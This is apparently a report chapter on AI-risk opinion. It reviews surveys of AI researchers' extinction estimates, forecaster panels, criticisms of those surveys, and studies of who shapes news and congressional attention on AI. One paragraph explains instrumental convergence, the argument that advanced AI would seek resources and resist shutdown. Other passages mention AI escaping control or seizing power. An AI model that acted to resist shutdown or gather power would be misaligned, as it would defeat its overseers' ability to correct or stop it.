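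Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen employees are asked in this way, "Do you think your company should stop training more powerful models?", and 600 answer "yes". About 500 of those answers come from people who flipped heads. The other 100 come from the roughly 500 who flipped tails, so about 20 percent of the staff want to stop. The coin adds noise, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 14 to 26 percent. That would still be a far better estimate of how common the view is than two dozen anonymous sources could provide.

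## What surveys of AI experts find

Surveys reach AI researchers who have never signed a letter or spoken to a reporter, so they are the best check on whether the letters represent the field. They are imperfect, though, because most invited researchers do not respond and a small change in a question can change the answers a lot.

### The AI Impacts survey

The most quoted figure in the debate, a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 the group invited everyone it could find who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered each person $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

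AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways. The largest group of respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ..." of the species. Two smaller, randomly chosen groups answered variants of this question. Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. For this, they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 points among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

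| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their total divided by their number. Suppose five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent. The median is 5, and the answers add up to 81, so the mean is 16.2, the same as in the first row of the table. If the most worried researcher had said 95 instead of 65, the mean would have risen to 22.2 and the median would have stayed at 5. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but the high mean is a sign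 that a minority is far more worried.

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet its median estimate was twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the gap between the means is too large to be likely by chance. Respondents probably found the outcome easier to imagine when the question named a cause. The mean also fell to 9 percent when they had to divide 100 points between good and bad outcomes. Few respondents seem to have had a settled estimate before the survey.

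Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

These figures are now three years old. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. They had apparently still not appeared in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human opinion. That paper put the same question to 241 language models. Their answer is hardly independent of human opinion, since the models learned from text that people wrote, probably including news stories about the survey.

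### An open question

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a public server since 2020 to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 replies. They thought that asking for probabilities hid the variety of researchers' opinions, so they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer. They sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

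| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 percent but worried most about misinformation because it is already happening, AI Impacts would report a median of 5 percent and UCL would report that nobody named existential risk. Both reports would be accurate. UCL's question measures what comes to mind first, and respondents can name only one worry, however many serious ones they have.

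The 3.4 percent also depends on how the team drew its categories. The team could have counted an answer about AI escaping human control under "alignment and control", and one about people losing their say over the future under "disempowerment". Adding these two categories to existential risk gives 8.4 percent, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority, but the most common worry reached only 10.6 percent.

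The UCL result casts some doubt on how seriously the AI Impacts respondents meant their numbers. A 5 percent chance of everyone dying amounts to an expected 400 million deaths or so, and it would be strange for someone who believed that figure to worry more about hype. Perhaps people name the problems they meet at work, or the ones they think somebody can fix. But some respondents who answered 5 percent probably meant "unlikely, though I can't rule it out".

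The two surveys agree fairly well where they overlap. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 86 percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals ranked seventh of the eleven by extreme concern.

UCL also traced some of the disagreement about extinction to whether respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, was inevitable. About half thought it was, and a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

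### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for other sources of disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom he had reached through a safety fellowship.

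Field asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A system told to cure a disease and a system told to make money would each do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its task after being switched off. Both would therefore have a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if nobody asked them to. Much of the argument that AI could escape human control depends on this idea.

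According to Field's abstract, only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. His detailed figures imply a higher number, since 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, leaving 37 percent who knew at least a little about it. Even by the higher figure, most of these experts had no working knowledge of a central argument in the debate. By contrast, none of them were unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms.

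Field describes two outlooks. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, expect to be able to switch it off, and think people exaggerate the risks. Others see future AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own. The beliefs within each outlook tend to go together, but Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25, which is weak, so his results don't show that experts fall into two separate camps. Many clearly don't, since 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

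The least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety ideas. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining their basic concepts, which assumes that learning the arguments makes people worry. But people who are already worried may also seek out the arguments. Some of Field's terms, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", are rare outside the safety community, so knowing them shows which books and blogs a person reads.

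The safety researchers in the sample could also account for much of the pattern. They chose their jobs because they were worried, and they learned the vocabulary at work. To separate these explanations, someone would have to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and then compare the two halves. Field did something similar on a small scale by giving each participant one of four short texts at random, but with fewer than 30 people per text, he could have detected only a large effect.

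Data from AI Impacts suggest that familiarity matters less than Field's results imply. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher probabilities of disaster, but the median among those who had thought about the subject little or not at all was still 5 percent.

Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have known more about what the newest models could do, or they may have absorbed their colleagues'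 beliefs. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show which explanation is right, and the interviewers chose whom to approach.

### What forecasters and safety leaders expect

The most recent detailed forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who usually know less about AI than the experts but more about making predictions.

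For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. The threshold is low compared with extinction, since an accident at one badly run chemical plant could meet it. Superforecasters have been more sceptical than experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried about this kind of event.

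The institute did not publish an extinction figure from this round. The closest forecast is for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
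|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about AI's danger may therefore come from different expectations of how fast AI will progress. Two experts who accept every number in this table will still differ fivefold in their estimates of the danger by 2100 if one expects slow progress and the other rapid progress.

A larger group was much more pessimistic about the near future. In late 2025, 272 international experts assessed 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds meant to refine a group's judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of becoming catastrophic within five years if nothing changed. Catastrophic meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were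 independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent.

The institute's panel gave estimates that imply about a 16 percent chance over a similar period, although its threshold for deaths was far lower. Its experts put the chance of a harm event by 2050 at 62 percent and, if one occurred, the chance that it would come by 2031 at one in four. Some of the gap comes from treating the 18 risks as independent, because one disaster could count under several of them. The rest may come from who took part or from the method, since people tend to give higher total probabilities when they consider dangers one at a time than when they consider them together.

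Estimates of extinction or something close to it vary even more:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

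*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the peer-reviewed version of the AI Impacts paper, cites the tournament figures from a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

The 59 safety leaders attended a private summit on existential risk and let the organisers share their answers. Most had built careers on the belief that the danger is large, so their high median is unsurprising. This selection doesn't show that they are wrong, but it means the median doesn't represent the opinion of AI researchers in general. Their question also covered every cause of disaster, including nuclear war.

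Their estimates varied widely, from 5 to 95 percent. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but still saw a significant chance that people permanently lose power. Although this group is the one most associated with the fear of AI systems seizing power, they leaned slightly towards devoting less of the field's effort to that risk, and 73 percent wanted to devote more to preventing people from using AI to seize power.

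### Criticisms of the AI Impacts survey

Because journalists cite the 5 percent figure so often, critics have examined the AI Impacts survey more closely than any other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects several of their objections, and Grace answers most of them, either in that article or in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Some critics object that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support groups that warn about AI, paid for the survey. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to make the sample less biased. The data and questions are public, so outsiders can check for manipulation. Still, a funder can influence which questions get asked without influencing the answers. The survey also has personal links to the letters.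 The paper thanks Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Dan Hendrycks for their help, and all three have organised or funded public warnings about AI. UCL's survey also had a sponsor with a point of view. It was part of a project called Public Voices in AI, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025), and the team concluded that the public should have more say.

Non-response is a more serious problem. If 15 percent of researchers replied and about half of those put the risk at 5 percent or more, the survey shows only that about 7 or 8 percent of those invited hold that view. The views of the other 85 percent are unknown. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent to almost the same question.

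Grace has good evidence that her survey wasn't skewed that badly by who chose to reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so worried researchers had no special reason to accept. About 95 percent of those who started also finished, so the extinction questions didn't drive many people away. The median was the same among respondents who had barely thought about the issue and so were unlikely to have joined out of concern. Women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply, but those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates than average, so having fewer of them would have lowered the result. This evidence makes a true median of zero very unlikely, but it can't exclude one of, say, 2 or 3 percent.

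She also points out that UCL's response rate was worse, at 4 percent. That comparison is slightly unfair, because AI Impacts counted everyone who answered any question, whereas the 4 percent covers only the replies that UCL kept for analysis. UCL reports that 7.6 percent of those invited started its survey. With either figure, a critic who dismisses the 5 percent because of non-response has to dismiss UCL's 3 percent as well.

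Some researchers also object to how the questions were worded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific society, read them and declined to take part because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. Grace answers that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers see an existential risk. That is fair, and half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms before they saw any mention of extinction.

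Grace concedes that wording has large effects. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but gave the same odds for every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. In the study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would change their estimates that much. Someone who means one in a million but feels they must type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5.

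Her most important concession is that the 5 percent covers extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that it isn't clear how much of it is for extinction itself. She says that share may be low. The headlines about a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore misstated what researchers had estimated.

Finally, people who are good at building AI may not be good at predicting its effects on society. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any careful risk analysis. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to all such percentages, arguing that no data support them and that a number makes a guess sound scientific. Grace accepts that her respondents aren't reliable forecasters, but thinks their guesses are still useful because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the survey refuted that claim.

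The researchers' record supports the doubts about their forecasting, even on technical questions. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts still put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 30 percent or less. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved one. The experts had badly underestimated the speed of progress, which doesn't prove that they underestimated the danger. But if the institute's panel is right that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, the experts' mistake about speed is a reason to take the panel's higher figures more seriously than its lower ones.

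### How the letters compare with the surveys

Experts agree on several questions about AI, despite their argument over extinction. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits at least balance its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 70 percent thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49 percent in 2016. Large majorities are concerned about false information and about authoritarian governments using AI to control people. Most researchers won't rule out a disaster on the scale of extinction, although few would name it as their main worry. They disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is, whether AGI is coming and how fast AI should advance.

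The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 matches these results more closely than the other letters do, because even people who think extinction is unlikely could sign it. But none of these surveys included a question about whether the risk should be a global priority, and the UCL answers suggest that many researchers would have named other dangers in the statement.

The pause letter went well beyond what the field agreed on. Seven months after it appeared, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Five percent chose "much slower", 30 percent "somewhat slower", 27 percent the current speed, and 38 percent a faster one. A six-month pause would take up a tenth of those five years, so some of the "somewhat slower" group might have supported the letter, but even if all of them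 had, only about a third of respondents would have done so.

Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Differences in the sample or the question, the Hugging Face break-in, and the employees' statement that summer could each explain part of the change. The result does not show that most researchers support the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, because a researcher can favour slowing down without wanting a ban.

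In their July 2026 statement, the employees asked for less, and their premise has fairly broad support. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were worried about automated AI research. In 2023 the median survey respondent gave about even odds that the argument for runaway acceleration was broadly correct. The surveys don't show whether researchers outside the companies want governments to build tools for pacing AI.

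The BCS letter, by contrast, understated researchers' concern. Three months after its signatories denied that AI was an existential threat, 58 percent of the researchers who answered a survey by AI Impacts put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent or more.

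## Who speaks in the news and whom lawmakers follow

Few people read surveys of AI researchers. Most hear instead from the researchers, executives and campaigners journalists choose to feature, who may not represent the field. Several teams have counted who appears in AI news and which dangers it covers. They found that a large share of the coverage goes to companies and their products, and very little to the risk of human extinction.

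### Sources in British and American news

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. Twelve percent mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problems companies offered to solve with it.

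Industry supplied about a third of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Academics made up 17 percent and government sources about 5 or 6 percent. The institute's news item gives the industry figure as a third of articles, but its later work shows it is a third of unique sources. If each person counts only once, an executive quoted by every outlet counts the same as a professor quoted by one, so the figure would understate how much readers heard from the best-known executives.

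The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) examined which academics get into the news about AI. The researchers searched 34 British and 80 American outlets, going back to 1980, for articles about AI that mentioned any of the 150 most cited AI academics in each country. In each country, ten people received at least 70 percent of the mentions, while more than half of the 150 received none.

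Forty-nine of the 300 academics also had ties to a company. They received 65 percent of the mentions but only 18 percent of the academic citations. On average, each was mentioned about nine times as often as an academic without such ties. The institute's statistical model, which adjusts for differences such as career length, puts the ratio at about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, but the institute warns that these estimates are very uncertain. The model showed no relationship between an academic's citations and their mentions in the news.

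Companies have bigger press offices than universities do, and one British technology journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some reporters admitted reusing quotes from other outlets' articles, so one appearance in the news can lead to several more. Companies also hire academics who are already well known, which may partly explain why company researchers appear in the news. Another British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind".

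The institute recorded academics' ties to companies, and its figures show that a professor quoted in an AI story may not be independent of the industry. Someone who had read fifty articles quoting AI academics might also have heard from only a handful of people. The institute didn't record the academics' opinions, so its figures can't show whether enthusiasts or critics got more space.

A few reporters write much of the coverage, too. Nguyen and Hekman, cited in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), studied 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets over 11 years. Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of them.

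### France and Sweden

In French news coverage of AI, politicians shared the attention with companies. Researchers analysed 13,795 articles about AI published in nine national newspapers between 2012 and June 2022. They used software to group passages by words that tended to occur together, and to map which people and organisations appeared in the same articles. Between 2016 and 2019, four groups stood out: technology companies and their bosses, French and European politicians, carmakers, and defence and aerospace firms. A much smaller group included a trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. However, a newspaper can name people without using them as sources. It might mention Mark Zuckerberg to criticise him, for example.

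Some of the criticism of AI in France began in 2019, when the city of Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival and newspapers started to write more about surveillance. From 2020, left-leaning papers concentrated on facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while right-leaning papers wrote more about innovation and the economy. Between 2020 and 2022, conspiracy theories made up about 9 percent of French-language Facebook discussion of AI, and cryptocurrency and automated trading made up another 18 percent.

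Newspaper opinion pages have a different mix of voices, at least in Sweden. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people in industry 15 and politicians 14. (The paper's breakdown by type of risk implies 16 and 12 for industry and politicians, which leaves the order unchanged.)

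Three researchers read the pieces and judged whether the main argument concerned a present or near-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk at all. Thirty-one pieces were about short-term risks and 11 were about long-term ones. Academics wrote eight of the 11, and people with industry ties wrote the other three. No politician, campaign group or academic computer scientist wrote about long-term risk, and most of the computer scientists wrote about short-term problems. One author can account for much of a small country's debate about existential risk, as a single mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces.

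Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics are steering the Swedish debate. Their count shows that academics wrote the most, but not that anyone followed them. Editors also choose which opinion pieces to print, and may prefer a professor to a company spokesperson. This makes the difference from the British findings less surprising, since companies get into the news pages by releasing products, while academics can get into the opinion pages by making an argument.

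### Which risks the news covers

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of countries. It covers English-language articles about AI published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers identified 12,385 articles that described a harm from AI, summarised each harm and sorted the summaries into seven categories. On 300 harms that the researchers had sorted themselves, GPT-4o scored 0.90 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

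| Share of articles that mention | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

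South African outlets paid the most attention to harms such as inequality, and Israeli outlets paid the least. Israeli outlets paid the most attention to discrimination and toxic content. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East help explain the two countries' coverage of discrimination, a plausible explanation that they did not test.

This study puts extinction in the same category as ordinary failures, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, and that category appeared in about 20 percent of American articles. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same three researchers counted existential risk separately, using 42,853 articles from 27 countries over the same period. Of the 16,312 articles that described a harm, 7 percent mentioned an existential one. Half mentioned harm to society, such as lost jobs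 or political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal harms or violations of people's rights.

By those figures, existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, or fewer than 3 percent of those collected. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that talk of extinction crowded out coverage of every other danger. But the figure is rough, because GPT-4o scored only 0.60 when sorting harms into the study's longer list of categories. The count also gives a passing remark the same weight as a front-page story. And the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because many were behind paywalls. Lab leaders may well get more space in publications that charge readers.

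The politics of American outlets affected what they covered. In the six-country study, right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of their articles, compared with 25 percent for left-wing outlets, but the two groups focused on different problems. Right-wing outlets complained, for example, that Google's Gemini pictured the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots seemed biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets covered cases such as mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested because of a facial recognition error.

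Right-wing outlets also gave more attention than left-wing outlets to malicious use (43 percent against 36) and less to economic, social and environmental harm (26 percent against 37). When they covered AI safety, they tended to write about the end of humanity, while left-wing outlets wrote about weak safeguards. The 27-country study found a similar but small difference. Existential risk appeared in 9 percent of articles on harms in right-wing outlets and 7 percent in left-wing outlets. Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few heavily covered stories could have shifted those outlets' percentages.

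### Coverage before and after the 2023 letters

There is little evidence on whether the 2023 letters changed news coverage. None of these studies compares the weeks before a letter with the weeks after it, and such a comparison would be difficult because other AI events could also have affected coverage. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the pause letter came days after GPT-4. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out in May, the same month as Sam Altman's first Senate hearing on AI.

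*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that news coverage associated AI more closely with dangers and risks after ChatGPT came out. Journalists could have been reacting to the chatbot, to the people warning about it, or to both. The Swedish opinion pieces support the first explanation, because their number began to rise in January 2023, more than two months before the pause letter. In February, a writer in *Göteborgs-Posten* accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Most of the growth was in pieces about short-term risks, which were not the main concern of the letters' organisers.

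Concern about AI was also common in the news before ChatGPT. Bruinsma and colleagues describe earlier research by Dennis Nguyen, who found that 47 percent of the AI-focused articles in a mostly American sample explicitly discussed risks such as surveillance, biased data and cybercrime. Mentions of risk had declined by 2020 and 2021, so a rise after 2022 might be partly a recovery.

A better test would count articles about extinction each day and compare that count with the number of articles about AI risks the letters didn't mention. If only the extinction articles increased sharply within a day or two of a letter, that would be good evidence that the letter caused the increase. The test would work best for a letter published in a week with little other news.

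*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) examines what people argue about rather than who started the argument. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans used software to find topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identify three main debates: how people should build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it, including whether to speed up or slow down its development. The pause letter belongs to the third debate. But Anthis and colleagues set out to build a theory rather than test a hypothesis, so their work doesn't measure how much any letter or leader contributed.

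### Whose attention comes first

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether American lawmakers follow the public on AI. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify tweets and articles that presented AI as a matter of ethics, innovation or competition with other countries.

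To test whether one group's attention comes before another's, researchers first see how well a group's own past predicts what it does next. If members of Congress tweeted a lot about AI last week, they will probably do so again this week. The researchers then add the other groups' past attention. With two weeks of history, as Schiff used, the equation for Congress is roughly

Congress this week = a constant + effects of Congress, the public and the *Times* in each of the last two weeks + error

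If the public's earlier tweets improve the prediction, the public's attention tends to come first. The researchers fit similar equations for the public and the *Times*, because influence could run in any direction.

Schiff found that a surge in public tweets predicted more tweets from Congress, but not the reverse. Public attention accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention. Coverage in the *Times* might also have predicted Congress's attention, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

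He also compared the groups two at a time within the same week. A typical increase in public tweets coincided with 1.5 extra tweets from Congress, which he calculates as a 22 percent rise. (His total of 1,477 tweets from Congress over three years gives a higher weekly average than the one he uses, which would make the rise about 16 percent.) A typical increase in tweets from Congress coincided with only a 2 percent rise in public tweets.

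This difference may mostly reflect how much each group tweets, rather than show that the public leads. Congress posts so few tweets about AI each week that the number can easily double from one week to the next, which is much harder with the public's 31,000. The same correlation will therefore appear as a large percentage change for Congress and a small one for the public. The two results had about the same statistical significance, as expected if they describe one correlation in opposite directions. The model with two weeks of history is better evidence of who moved first.

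Even that model cannot prove that the public influenced Congress. If a company releases a striking product, enthusiasts may tweet about it the same day, while a senator's staff take ten days to write something. Public tweets would then predict the senator's tweets even if the senator never saw them. The public may also discuss an AI hearing for a week before any member of Congress does, even though Congress prompted the discussion by announcing the hearing. Schiff warns against reading his results as strictly causal.

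The people counted as "the public" were also only those who used #AI on Twitter between 2017 and 2019. Many probably worked in technology, which may be why they wrote far more about innovation than ethics. The link with Congress was clear for tweets about innovation but not for those about ethics or competition. However, the estimated effect for ethics in the same-week comparison was 13 percent, and Congress tweeted so little about ethics that the study could have missed a real effect.

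Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the share of the public's AI tweets that did so rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Lawmakers must have got much of their interest in ethics from sources other than the public. It could have come from academics, campaigners or company executives, but Schiff did not track any of these groups separately, so his study can't show whether lawmakers follow technology leaders.

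### Who testifies and advises

Witness lists show more directly whom lawmakers hear from. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified over 15 hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and read their testimony for common themes.

She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten of sixteen as industry, which doesn't match her total of 21. Her own list is more mixed. Of the 17 witnesses in the first five hearings, she places 8 in the technology industry alone, including Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. She places two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, in both industry and academia. Marcus often criticizes the industry, and both men had signed the pause letter. Companies were the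 largest group, but senators also heard from some of the companies' best-known opponents.

Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values. She argues that the ideas came from industry and that senators often repeated them without industry's qualifications. For example, Altman told the subcommittee that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

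The order of events does not always fit this explanation. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia as saying that the AI genie is "already out of the bottle", and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Both men were probably repeating a cliché. People outside industry also made large promises. Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed the pause letter, made the biggest when he estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

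The hearings also show that experts can get an issue discussed without winning the argument. Blumenthal brought up their call for a pause himself, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Governments sometimes give executives a more formal role. Leach cites Meredith Whittaker's account of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government and was led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and other technology executives. In March 2020, the commission recommended that the government pay for a national AI research infrastructure. Companies that sell computing power stood to gain from that advice.

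Six hearings of one subcommittee can't represent Congress, let alone other governments. Committees also choose their witnesses, so a long list of executives may show whom senators wanted to hear from as much as who influenced them. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, uses software to find themes in presidential speeches and congressional records. Its abstract describes the method but gives no results.

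### Leaders, events and products

Public figures have sometimes prompted news coverage of AI risk. In France, newspapers began to cover the dangers of AI in 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Musk and others signed an open letter about autonomous weapons. The number of French articles about AI jumped in 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy.

Technical progress has probably mattered more to the total amount of coverage. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a study by Xian and colleagues, who found that news about generative AI spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. The launch of ChatGPT had a similar effect on Swedish opinion pages, even though OpenAI did not issue a warning about extinction with it.

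Leaders and products are not really separate explanations, because leaders decide when to release products. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before its chief scientist published an essay on the danger of racing ahead. Even with a careful count of articles, it would be hard to separate the effect of the warning from that of the product.

Product releases and other events seem to determine when AI gets attention. Company leaders have an advantage because they control many of those events and journalists already know to call them. There is much less evidence that leaders decide which dangers the public hears about. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023, yet news coverage from 2022 to 2024 was far more likely to mention lost jobs, political manipulation or discrimination than extinction.

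## Experiments on how audiences respond to warnings

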